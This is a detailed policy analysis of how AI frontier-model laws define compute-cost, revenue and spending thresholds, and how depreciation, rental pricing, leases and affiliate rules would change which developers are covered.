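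National accountants measure how much of a country's capital is used up in a year, which they call consumption of fixed capital. They value it at what the same equipment would cost now rather than what the company paid. The choice matters because, as Rajgopal points out, a company that bought its chips at the height of a shortage carries a higher cost in its books than one that bought the same chips a year later. On a five-year life, the example run would cost $87 million at $40,000 per accelerator and $71 million at $30,000. Current prices would give both companies the same figure. If equal computing power now cost 28% less than when the chips were new, as Cottier and colleagues' trend implies after one year, that figure would be $69 million.

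Official depreciation rates can be far off for new kinds of asset. American statisticians write software off at 33% to 55% a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models easily, and found that a leading model's share of revenue fell by 96% in its first year. But the market grew so fast that the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less in dollars than at the start. A trained model may therefore be losing value far faster than the official rate if measured by its share of revenue, or hardly at all if measured by its dollar sales.

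Zhang and colleagues also warn against spreading the cost of a model over the life of the chips that trained it, since the two are separate assets. A threshold should therefore count all of the chips' depreciation during the run once, as part of the run's cost. Otherwise, a developer that recorded the finished model as an asset and spread its cost over five years could report only about $17 million of the example run's $87 million as one year's cost.

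### The user cost of capital

None of these systems charges for the money tied up in the chips. A developer that spends $2 billion on hardware either pays interest or gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. Economists include this in the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of holding an asset, which Dale Jorgenson made a standard tool in the 1960s:

u = P(r + d − p)

- u is the cost of using one accelerator for a year.
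- P is its current price.
- r is the yearly interest rate, or the return the owner requires.
- d is the share of its value that it loses each year through wear.
- p is the yearly change in the price of equal computing power, which is negative when prices fall.

Suppose the price is $40,000, the required return r is 10%, and wear d is zero, since Cottier and colleagues found breakdowns negligible. Let p be their 32% yearly fall in value. Then u = 40,000 × (0.10 + 0 + 0.32) = $16,800 a year, or $1.92 an hour. At this rate, the example run costs $138 million in hardware, including about $33 million in interest, and $160 million with power and upkeep. With r and d at zero, the formula gives Cottier and colleagues' result.

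The user cost is probably the best measure of what the run cost its owner, but it is also the easiest to lower by changing assumptions. If the developer expects a shortage to keep chip prices steady, p is zero, u falls to $4,000 and the run costs $54 million. Even a good-faith forecast of chip prices could therefore change the total by more than $100 million.

### Which method is hardest to bend

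The next table shows the cost of the example run under each method. It assumes that the developer buys newly released chips in January and trains either that year or the next. Each figure is 60 days' worth of the hardware cost for the year of training, plus power and upkeep.

| Method | Run in the first year | Run in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, three years | $131 million | $131 million |
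| Straight line, five years | $87 million | $87 million |
| Double-declining balance, five years | $153 million | $101 million |
| Cottier and colleagues | $128 million | $98 million |
| US tax, regular schedule | $87 million | $127 million |
| US tax, immediate deduction | $350 million | $22 million |
| Current replacement cost, five years | $87 million | $69 million |
| User cost at a 10% return | $160 million | $122 million |

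A company's own estimate of its hardware's useful life is usually the most accurate, because the company knows when it plans to replace its machines. But assuming a longer life raises reported profit and lowers the cost of a run, so a developer near a threshold has two reasons to lengthen its estimate and only the prospect of a later write-off to discourage it. Auditors are a weak check, since they have accepted lives of four, five, five and a half and six years for servers. The cost of the same run is $104 million at four years and $76 million at six.

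The main advantage of tax schedules is that they are the same for everyone. A company can still decline the immediate deduction for a whole class of equipment and use the regular schedule instead, or change the result by delaying a run from December to January. Congress also changes the rates for fiscal policy reasons unrelated to AI. A threshold tied to the tax deduction would have changed its meaning in 2025 because Congress wanted more investment.

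Current replacement cost and Cottier and colleagues' method both depend on market prices that no single developer controls. Somebody would have to publish the prices every year, and a chip shortage could determine whether a run crosses a threshold. Developers could also lower their figures by training on older chips, though the reduction would partly reflect a real saving, since older chips cost less to use up.

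The convention hardest to manipulate is probably a useful life fixed in the rule itself, with straight-line depreciation of the purchase price, no resale value, and no reference to the company's accounts. It would misstate some developers' costs. With a four-year life, the example run would cost $104 million even for a company that kept its chips for six years. By setting the useful life, the legislature would in effect decide whether runs like this one are covered, but it would do so once, in public, and in the same way for every owner. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem for its $1 billion spending test by disregarding whether a company expensed or capitalised the money.

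A rule that fixed the hardware's useful life would also have to specify how to count idle time. At 80% use, the cost under a four-year life rises from $104 million to $124 million. The rule could set utilisation, h, at 1 for everyone or take it from the cluster's logs. Logs would be more accurate, but using them would penalise a developer for keeping spare chips ready to replace broken ones.

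## Pricing rented and owned hardware alike

A law that fixed the useful life of chips would give every owner the same hourly charge, but it would not apply to developers that rent. The example run would still cost a renter $144 million and an owner using a five-year chip life $87 million, so a $100 million threshold would miss the owner, even though the owner has bought $2 billion worth of chips.

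The gap is about 79 cents an hour. Part of it is the cloud company's profit, and the rest pays for buildings, staff, interest and the hours when nobody rents the chips. An owner bears most of these costs too, but the five-year calculation leaves them out. The two figures would match if the owner expected its chips to last only about 2.7 years.

### Two prices for the same models

For real models the gap can be much wider. Cottier and colleagues compared their amortised costs with a second estimate, which multiplied each run's chip-hours by a cloud rental price. The rental figures were about twice as high on average. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published many of them in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Cottier and his colleague Robi Rahman also led that work, so the difference comes from the method rather than from conflicting evidence.

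| Model | Amortised cost | Cost at rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |
| BLOOM-176B | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | $30 million | $191 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $490 million | $490 million |

Gemini Ultra is the model whose two cost figures fall on either side of $100 million. They differ more than sixfold because Google makes its own TPUs for much less than customers pay to rent them. Neither state's rule would have covered the model anyway, because the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put its training compute at about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of what each rule required. GPT-4 is below $100 million by both figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more than that, but he may have been including experiments and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that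 hardware alone cost $90 million over the model's whole development.

Reported spending doesn't show which method is more accurate. The BLOOM project cost about $3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. That suggests the run cost about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortised estimate. Meta's engineers logged a cost of $2,500 an hour for OPT-175B over 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, which is above even the rental estimate.

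For Grok 4, rental prices and an owner's costs both give an estimate of $490 million. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours and priced them at $1.90 to $2.20 each. It then calculated what the run would cost an owner whose chips lose value as better ones come out. With five-year straight-line depreciation, the owner's cost would be about $300 million, so the match depends on fast depreciation and on H100s having become cheap to rent.

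Rental estimates can also differ. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the training cost of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for that model, so the estimate implies a price of about $5.50 an hour. At the $2 an hour used in the example, the run would have cost $62 million.

### The wording of the two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have treated renters and owners alike by pricing all compute as if it were rented. A developer would have calculated its cost from "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", using its own reasonable assessment of those prices. The owner in the example would multiply its 72 million hours by the market price, get $144 million, and be covered like the renter, regardless of what it had paid for the chips or how long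 it expected them to last.

New York's original act used nearly the same formula, though it specified "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" and began the definition with "the cost incurred to pay for compute". The second phrase fits owners badly because they don't pay for compute by the hour. But the rest of the definition makes the calculation hypothetical, so an owner who argued that it didn't cover owned hardware would probably have lost.

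Pricing compute at the start of training suits a law whose duties begin then. SB 1047 required a developer to have a safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down before it started to train. If the price had changed with the market during training, a developer could have found out halfway through that it had needed a protocol before it started.

The formula also puts a price on the TPUs that Google rents out but doesn't sell. A chip that a company designs and keeps entirely for itself would still have no market price.

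The pricing definition in New York's bill is generous to developers but less clear than it looks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

### Which market price

In July 2026, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* found H100 rental listings from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. At those prices, the example run would cost between $99 million and $885 million.

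Average rental rates also vary with how they are measured. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The example run costs $197 million at the first rate and $254 million at the second.

New York's word "published" seems to point to advertised rates, but most GPU rentals aren't made at those rates. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that buyers and sellers negotiate most rentals privately, for six months or longer, and rarely disclose the price. Posted on-demand prices stay flat for long periods and then jump. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, the prices were well below the public lists, and they decided that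 the listed price for a three-year commitment was the closest to what a developer would pay. A developer could still argue that contract prices are "published" too, because SemiAnalysis publishes its own survey of them.

Contract length matters for the same reason. Nobody rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, even though a 60-day run resembles a short rental. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked couldn't supply even 64 chips. AI laboratories usually reserve large clusters for four or five years. An on-demand price for a few machines is therefore for a product that frontier developers don't buy, and neither law specified which product to price.

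The cost estimate also depends on how prices are averaged. Suppose customers buy 90% of all hours on contract at $2 and the other 10% on demand at $6. The volume-weighted average is $2.40, which puts the example run at $173 million. A simple average of the two prices is $4, which puts it at $288 million. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean built not to jump when a seller enters or leaves the sample. The medians in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) use whatever listings are present each month, so a change in who advertises can move them.

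SB 1047 didn't specify the chip either. Sarı groups chips by age, and in November 2026 the median on-demand price was $5.45 an hour for the newest group, $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, and $1.06 for older ones. At these prices, the example run would cost $392 million, $115 million or $76 million. The sensible reading is that a developer should use the price of the chip it trained on. Even then, two developers can have different costs for the same number of operations. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. The B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $290 million on B200s, compared with $192 million on H100s at October's transaction price.

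New York limited the average price to the United States, while California set no geographic limit. Under California's wording, a developer could have argued for a world average that included cheaper markets. Under New York's, a company that trained its model abroad would have used American prices. Those prices are inaccurate for that company, but using them removes any reason to move a training run to lower its counted cost.

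### Shares instead of money

Some developers don't pay for their compute in cash. A cloud company may invest in an AI laboratory and supply computing power as part of the deal, or accept shares as payment. If a law counted what a developer spent, the terms of the deal could affect whether the developer was covered. If a cloud company supplied the 72 million hours of the example run in exchange for shares that the two sides valued at $90 million, the developer would pay the equivalent of $1.25 an hour, and the run's total cost would be below the threshold. The valuation would be hard to check because a private company's shares have no public price.

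The market-price formula counts the hours of compute, so the result doesn't depend on what the developer gave for them. Under international accounting standards, a company that pays a supplier in shares normally records the value of what it received, while under American standards it records the value of the shares it gave. The international approach is better for a compute threshold because cloud compute has an observable price and a start-up's shares don't.

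These deals can still distort the average. If a cloud company sells computing time at $1 an hour to a laboratory it partly owns, and an index includes the sale, the market price used for everyone falls. An index for legal use would have to exclude sales between related companies.

### Choosing the start date

In October 2025, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis reports, it cost $2.35. The example run would have cost $122 million in October and $169 million in March. Prices for newer chips rose faster. The venture investor Tom Tunguz followed an index in which the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, so a developer that started a run in mid-April would have reported more than twice the cost of the same run started in early March.

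Hardly any company would delay a frontier model for months to lower a regulatory figure. A developer could lower it more easily by starting small, because the price is fixed at the start but the size of the run isn't. It could begin training on 1,000 chips while prices were low, add the other 49,000 later, and price the whole run at the earlier rate, truthfully saying that training had started then. Pricing each month's hours at that month's rate would prevent this, but then the developer wouldn't know its cost in advance.

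Both laws left all of these choices to the developer, provided its assessment was reasonable. A run of 10^26 operations at 56% utilisation, which is within the usual range, takes about 50 million H100-hours. In autumn 2026, the developer could have reported the cost as $80 million using Sarı's median for that generation of chips, $137 million using the transaction index, or $176 million using advertised rates, and defended any of these as an average market price.

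According to Foley & Lardner, the July 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule, which would have provided better price data. The official summary of the bill that the legislature passed in August doesn't mention this requirement.

### Rental prices since 2023

No public series tracks the price of an H100-hour using a single definition from 2023 to late 2026. SemiAnalysis has recorded contract prices since 2023, but it makes only its one-year H100 index public. The table combines that index with other measures, so small differences between rows may reflect differences in measurement rather than in market prices.

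| Date | Kind of price | Per H100-hour | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asking prices during the shortage, from industry accounts | About $4 to $8 | $288 million to $576 million |
| Grok 4's training | Rental range used by Epoch AI | $1.90 to $2.20 | $137 million to $158 million |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | $1.70 | $122 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | $169 million |
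| October 2026 | Transactions, EconoTimes | $2.74 | $197 million |
| October 2026 | Median advertised rate, EconoTimes | $3.53 | $254 million |

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected rental prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived. Then demand from AI agents and image generators filled the spare capacity, and more expensive memory chips raised the price of new servers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts in 2026 at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. An owner that had depreciated its chips steadily over that period would show a lower cost each year for a machine that still rented at its original rate.

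### When a run costs less than $100 million

Both laws required a model to pass two tests, more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. At the example's speed, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours. The cost falls below $100 million when the price drops below:

$100 million / 70.2 million hours ≈ $1.42 an hour

Below that price, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations and still not be covered. A reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that this loophole would get easier to use as hardware became cheaper.

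The break-even price rises in proportion to utilisation, because a more efficient developer needs fewer hours. At 50% utilisation it is about $1.78, which was above the one-year contract price in October 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost such a developer $95 million that month, too little for the law to cover it, and $132 million in March 2026, when the law would have covered it.

In 2024, Foley & Lardner described the two thresholds as roughly equivalent but expected the cost test to become the stricter one, because the statute fixed the dollar figure and $100 million would buy more computing every year. Stanford HAI's 2025 report cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year. Rents that followed that trend would fall from $2 an hour to below $1.42 within a year. Prices rose during 2026 instead, which only postponed the problem.

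At $1 an hour, the cost test would exempt runs of up to 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and at 50 cents, up to 2.8 × 10^26. SB 1047 would also have raised the $100 million threshold each year in line with consumer prices in California, which would have widened the exemption. With 3% annual inflation, the threshold would reach $116 million after five years. Adjusting for inflation makes sense for a fine, but consumer prices have little to do with the price of computing.

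From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold in SB 1047 but not the $100 million cost threshold. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations to cover smaller models, every run that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt. At October 2026's transaction price and the example's speed, that exemption covers runs below about 5 × 10^25 operations. When a law requires both tests, a fixed dollar amount can therefore prevent a lower compute threshold from covering more models.

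### Leases that stopped just short

Accountants have long treated renters and owners differently. From 1976, American rules required a company to put a leased asset and the related debt on its balance sheet if the lease was close enough to a purchase. Otherwise, the company recorded only the rent as it came due and disclosed its future payments in a footnote. Under the two numerical tests, a lease counted as a purchase if it covered at least 75% of the asset's economic life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value.

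Companies wrote leases to fall just short of those numbers. Suppose the developer of the example run leases its chips, each worth $40,000 with an expected life of five years. A 44-month lease covers 73% of that life. At $970 a month and a 10% discount rate, the payments are worth about $35,600 today, or 89% of the price. The developer controls 50,000 chips for most of their useful life and owes payments worth $1.78 billion, but neither the chips nor the obligation appears on its balance sheet.

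In 2005, Securities and Exchange Commission staff estimated that American public companies had about $1.25 trillion of future payments under operating leases that were not on their balance sheets. Standard-setters replaced the lease accounting rules in 2016 with ASC 842 in the United States and IFRS 16 internationally, and public companies began to apply them in 2019. Both put nearly all leases longer than 12 months on the balance sheet, whatever share of the asset's life they cover.

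Under the new rules, a lease of 12 months or less can still stay off the balance sheet. A contract counts as a lease only if the customer controls a particular asset, so cloud capacity on machines that the provider can swap at will is usually a service. SemiAnalysis describes long contracts in which AI laboratories help to design the cluster and run it themselves, and these probably count as leases. The guidance to the American standard still includes the percentages as one reasonable way to decide how a company spreads the expense, but they no longer determine whether the debt appears on the balance sheet.

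A cost threshold that depended on whether a developer owned or rented its hardware would recreate the old problem, because the same deal can take either form. A developer could sell its chips to a finance company and lease them back, or buy chips it had been leasing, depending on which gave the lower cost under the threshold. SB 1047 avoided this by making the form of the deal irrelevant, much as the newer lease standards mostly do.

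### Rents that nobody pays

National statisticians have priced owned assets at market rents for decades. When a family rents its home, the rent counts towards GDP. Without an adjustment, GDP would fall if the family bought the home, although nobody's living conditions had changed. Under the international *System of National Accounts*, statisticians therefore add the rent that owners would have paid for similar homes.

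Statisticians estimate rent for owner-occupied homes by sorting homes by features such as size and location, then giving each group of owned homes the average rent of similar rented ones. The same method could work for compute, with groups defined by chip, network and contract length, and it would answer several questions that the two American laws left to developers.

The method works only if there are enough rented homes to compare with. EU rules let a country use the user-cost method instead, adding up what ownership costs, if fewer than about 10% of its homes are privately rented and private rents differ greatly from other rents, for example by a factor of three. Similarly, a chip that no cloud company rents out has no market rent of its own. A regulator could use the user cost of the capital, which the previous section calculated, or the rent of a comparable chip adjusted for speed.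 The rent is harder to manipulate because the user cost depends on the owner's forecasts.

Tax authorities have a similar problem when related companies trade with each other. If an AI laboratory rents its chips from a sister company in a low-tax country, raising the rent by $1 an hour shifts $72 million of profit out of the laboratory's country for the example run. Under the arm's-length principle, which most countries apply, related companies must calculate their taxes as if they had charged each other what unrelated companies would.

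Under American regulations, comparable sales give a range of acceptable prices. When the comparisons are imperfect, the authorities normally use the middle half of the prices, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. They leave a company alone if its price falls inside that range and normally adjust the price to the median if it falls outside. SemiAnalysis reports the same middle half for its index, from a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. But a regulator enforcing a threshold would have to use the median from the start, because if any price in the range were allowed, every developer near the line would choose the 25th percentile.

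### Tax credits and government contracts

Under the American tax credit for research, a company can count what it pays others for the right to use computers in qualifying research, but not depreciation on computers it owns. If the example run qualified, a renter could count $144 million, while an owner could count nothing for its chips. Under the most common formula, each extra dollar of qualifying expense earns up to 14 cents of credit in the year a company spends it, so renting could be worth as much as $20 million in credit.

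Two companies could exploit this by renting their computers to each other. Congress anticipated this, so a company can't count its computer rent to the extent that it receives rent for substantially identical equipment. Payments within a corporate group don't count either. Drafters who favour either renting or owning generally need rules like these to stop companies from switching only on paper.

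Government contracts have the opposite problem. When a federal agency reimburses a contractor's costs, the contractor gains from renting a building or machine from its own subsidiary at a high price. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lets the contractor claim such rent only up to the normal cost of ownership, such as depreciation, taxes, insurance and maintenance. With the example's figures, a laboratory that rented chips from a sister company at $2 an hour could claim about $87 million of its $144 million rent. If the sister company regularly rents the same kind of equipment to outsiders, the rule allows a normal market rent.

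A regulator with a cost threshold should want the reverse, because a developer near the threshold gains from a low rent. The equivalent rule would set a minimum rent. If a laboratory rents from a company in its own group, the regulator would use the market price whenever the internal price is lower. The exception for equipment that outsiders also rent is still relevant, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to the public, and their public prices can be compared with their internal ones.

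### Market price or actual cost

A market price misstates what almost every firm spends on compute. Google's amortised cost for Gemini Ultra may have been less than a sixth of the cost at rental prices, while a start-up that rents a small cluster at short notice may pay twice what a large laboratory pays for the same chip. If a cost threshold is meant to show whether a company can afford the duties, the actual cost is more useful to a regulator.

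But a developer can change its reported costs by changing only its accounts and contracts. The developer of the example run could report $87 million if it depreciated the hardware over five years, $76 million over six years, or $72 million if an affiliate charged it $1 an hour. At a common market price of $2 an hour, the reported cost would be $144 million in every case. A cloud company's usage records can confirm the hours, and no auditor has to judge a forecast of resale values.

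The market price also makes economic sense because it counts the rental income an owner gives up by using its own chips. In March 2026, providers had sold out of H100s, and some customers were subletting parts of the clusters they had rented. An owner that trained a model on its own chips that month gave up the chance to rent them out at $2.35 an hour, or about $169 million for the example run, which is twice the cost its accounts would show.

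The drawback is that market prices change for reasons unrelated to any model. The example run became 61% more expensive between the October 2025 contract price and the October 2026 transaction price, although the chips did the same work. Part of that rise may come from comparing two different measures, which shows the risk of relying on whichever index is available. Developers would also have a reason to influence an index that decided whether the law covered them. Banks manipulated Libor, an interest-rate benchmark compiled from their own estimates, because contracts worth trillions of dollars depended on it. The participants in a survey of GPU prices may likewise include developers that the law is meant to cover.

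Pricing every hour alike also removes much of what a cost test was supposed to add. Cost becomes accelerator-hours multiplied by a shared price, so it is mostly another measure of compute, with a conversion rate that changes every month. It no longer distinguishes rich developers from poor ones. Revenue or total spending does that better, and California and New York have both ended up using revenue tests.

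If a legislature wants a cost test for individual models, the market price is the better basis, provided the regulator publishes it. The regulator would set one price for each type of chip, based on contracts between unrelated companies over the previous 12 months, and the developer would report only the hours it used. The developer could still choose which chip to train on and when to start, but changing either just to lower the calculated cost is expensive.

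A mixed rule that uses invoices for renters and the market price for owners favors the largest renters, because they negotiate the lowest rates. For 60 million H100-hours, a laboratory that had negotiated its rent down to $1.60 an hour would report $96 million, while a smaller one paying the median advertised rate would report $212 million.

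## Adding up revenue and spending across companies and years

Tests based on a developer's revenue or total spending avoid most questions about chips, but they need rules for which companies to add together, how many years to cover, and what counts as revenue or spending.

### New York's change of test

New York's first version already had a developer-wide total. The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025) defined a large developer as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. An ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so the total mattered only for distilled models, which counted as frontier models from $5 million each. A company that distilled three models at $28 million each would have spent $84 million and had no duties, but a fourth would have raised its total to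 $112 million and made it a large developer.

The total counted spending from all years, so a developer that trained one expensive model in 2027 would still have been a large developer in 2037. No clause added affiliates' spending together, so two sister companies that each distilled two of those student models would both have stayed under $100 million, unless the state treated them as one person, which the definition of a person allowed for a "group of persons acting in concert".

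Governor Kathy Hochul stated a different objection, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's law (City & State, 2025) and had reportedly threatened a veto if she didn't get it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) quotes the aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change because it reduced the patchwork of state rules.

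None of these is a reason to think revenue measures anything better than compute cost does. New York mostly wanted to match California, which saves developers from having to work out their status twice.

An early version of California's SB 53 told the state's attorney general to consider three things when updating the definition of a large developer: whether a developer could know its status before training, whether the test was simple, and whether outsiders could verify it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists these criteria in the same analysis that added a revenue test. Revenue fits them well because the figure is final on 31 December, nearly every company already calculates it, and auditors check it at listed companies. Compute cost fits them poorly, since a developer could have defended any figure from $80 million to $176 million for the same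 run in autumn 2026.

However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. In June 2025, the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out concluded that generic developer-level thresholds seemed undesirable, and it preferred training compute combined with other measures. SB 53 uses both a revenue threshold and a training compute threshold.

### The case for regulating developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), makes the fullest argument for going further. It proposes that a company's characteristics, rather than a model's, determine whether the law applies. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

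They argue, in part, that training compute is too hard to define. They raise the questions about synthetic data and restarts covered in earlier sections, and add a harder one. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient architecture, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the successor counts as covered because a covered model helped design it, which they wouldn't need to do under a spending test.

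Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks can't be traced to any one model. A developer could let a rival state steal an algorithmic secret, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, although none of them comes near a compute threshold. American law regulates drugs one by one because a finished drug doesn't change. It regulates many banks by size because a bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Their approach would also spare regulators from deciding when an updated model becomes a new one, since a covered company could report at regular intervals.

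They acknowledge that a company could split its spending among several legal entities, but they reply that courts already look through such structures in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. That is a good answer for sham structures, but a weaker one for a joint venture that two companies formed for ordinary business reasons.

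The other objection, which they admit they can't answer very well, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier. The research budgets in the section on failed runs suggest that this is already a problem. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year and MiniMax spent $141 million, so at a constant pace neither would reach $1 billion in three years on compute alone.

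A spending test also replaces one measurement problem with another. Someone has to decide which spending was for advanced AI, and they can't use a cluster's logs to determine how much of an engineer's salary was for research.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts

A June 2026 draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also defined large developers by revenue, as those with more than $500 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act draws on that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*) but adds a spending test. Its sponsors wanted requirements that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

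In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, no AI bill approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The U.S. House of Representatives text defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. These amounts count whether a company expenses, capitalises, deducts or amortises them. On the first day of every month, a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations adds up its own and its affiliates' expenditures over the previous 36 months.

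| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

A developer has to meet both figures in a row. Spending on the example run's 50,000 accelerators depends on how the developer got them.

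| How the developer gets the chips | Amount in the 36-month window |
|---|---|
| Buys them, and the full price counts | $2 billion |
| Buys them, and only depreciation over five years counts | $1.2 billion |
| Rents them for the one 60-day run | $144 million |
| Rents them for all 36 months at $2 an hour | $2.63 billion |

The wording favours counting the full price, because the developer paid the $2 billion and depreciation is only an accounting charge. If the full price counts, the purchase alone puts the developer over $1 billion for 36 monthly tests, starting with the next one, although the chips may run for two more years after that. If depreciation counted instead, the total would reach $1 billion only after 30 months and stay there until month 66, when the chips would be old. Counting the full price works better because it covers the developer while its chips are new enough for frontier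 training.

The choice of useful life therefore does not affect the total. A building's price counts when the developer pays for it, to the extent that the building is for AI development.

### What the definition leaves open

The total depends heavily on how "attributable" is read. Serving customers isn't on the list of activities, so a developer that uses its chips for both development and serving customers would presumably divide the price between them. If 40% of the use is development, $800 million of the purchase counts. Three years of power and upkeep for that share, at the example's $0.30 an hour, add $158 million, for a total of $958 million. If development is 42% of the use, the total passes $1 billion.

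The developer also has to choose the period over which it measures development's share of chip use. Suppose it uses the chips 80% for development in the first year and 20% in each of the next four. Using the first year's share would count $1.6 billion of the price in the window, while using the five-year average of 32% would count $640 million. The bill has no rule for choosing the period, and on the day of purchase both figures are forecasts.

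Staff costs also have to be split between development and other work. If a laboratory spends $700 million on development compute and $500 million on payroll, its development spending passes $1 billion if it assigns 70% of the payroll to development, but not if it assigns 50%. The American research tax credit has a workable rule for this. A company counts all of an employee's wages if the employee spends at least 80% of their time on qualifying research, and otherwise counts only the actual share.

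Payment in shares is probably covered, but the bill's text isn't explicit. American companies deduct wages that they pay in stock, so "paid" doesn't have to mean cash. A start-up that received $700 million of computing for shares and spent $600 million in cash would have a total of $1.3 billion if shares count, and $600 million if only cash does. The bill also doesn't give a method for valuing a private company's shares.

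"Paid or incurred" is also tax language, and in the tax code its meaning normally depends on the taxpayer's accounting method. Companies on a cash basis count a cost when they pay it, and others count it when they owe it and the goods have arrived. If a developer pays for chips in December and gets them in April, the bill doesn't specify which month counts. The choice of month matters little at first, because it delays coverage by at most four months, but it also determines when the purchase leaves the window.

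The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI of any kind, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample covers only work towards models that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks. Under the Act, a carmaker that spent $900 million on self-driving software and $150 million on a language model above 10^26 operations would have over $1 billion in AI spending.

It also counts spending on security and evaluation. A developer that had spent $980 million would become a large developer by paying $20 million for extra safety testing. Casper and colleagues would exempt such spending. The incentive to skimp on security and evaluation is probably weak, since a company that size will usually pass $1 billion within a month or two anyway.

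### Control and affiliates

All three texts count affiliates' revenue toward a developer's total, and the FRONTIER Act also counts their spending. California's definition of an affiliate, as CounselStack reproduces it, and New York's both cover companies linked by control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act's definition refers only to control through an intermediary. Read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that a laboratory owns directly. If that subsidiary bought the 50,000 chips, the $2 billion would not count toward the laboratory's total, but it would if the laboratory owned the subsidiary through a holding company. This is surely a drafting error, and a court might not apply the definition literally, but fines under the bill run to $1 million a day.

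None of the three texts defines control, and other fields define it in different ways. In financial reporting, a parent company consolidates every company it controls, adding their revenue to its own as if they were one business. Under international standards, a company controls another if it can direct the other's main activities and use that power to affect its own returns. An investor with 45% of the votes can meet that test if the remaining votes are spread among many small shareholders.

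Under American tax law, a parent and subsidiary form a controlled group if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary, or more than 50% for some purposes, including the research credit. Congress tightened these rules in 1969 because one business could split itself into dozens of corporations and claim the low tax rate on the first $25,000 of each one's profit. A percentage test is easy to check, but an investor can avoid it by stopping at 50%. The accounting test is harder to avoid, but it takes judgement, and a developer may not know the result until its auditors reach a conclusion.

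Consolidation also prevents double counting, which the AI laws don't address. Suppose a company rents chips to its sister laboratory for $300 million a year, and the laboratory earns $260 million from customers. Their gross revenues add up to $560 million, which is over the $500 million threshold, even though outsiders paid the group only $260 million. A regulator should leave out payments within the group, as consolidated accounts do.

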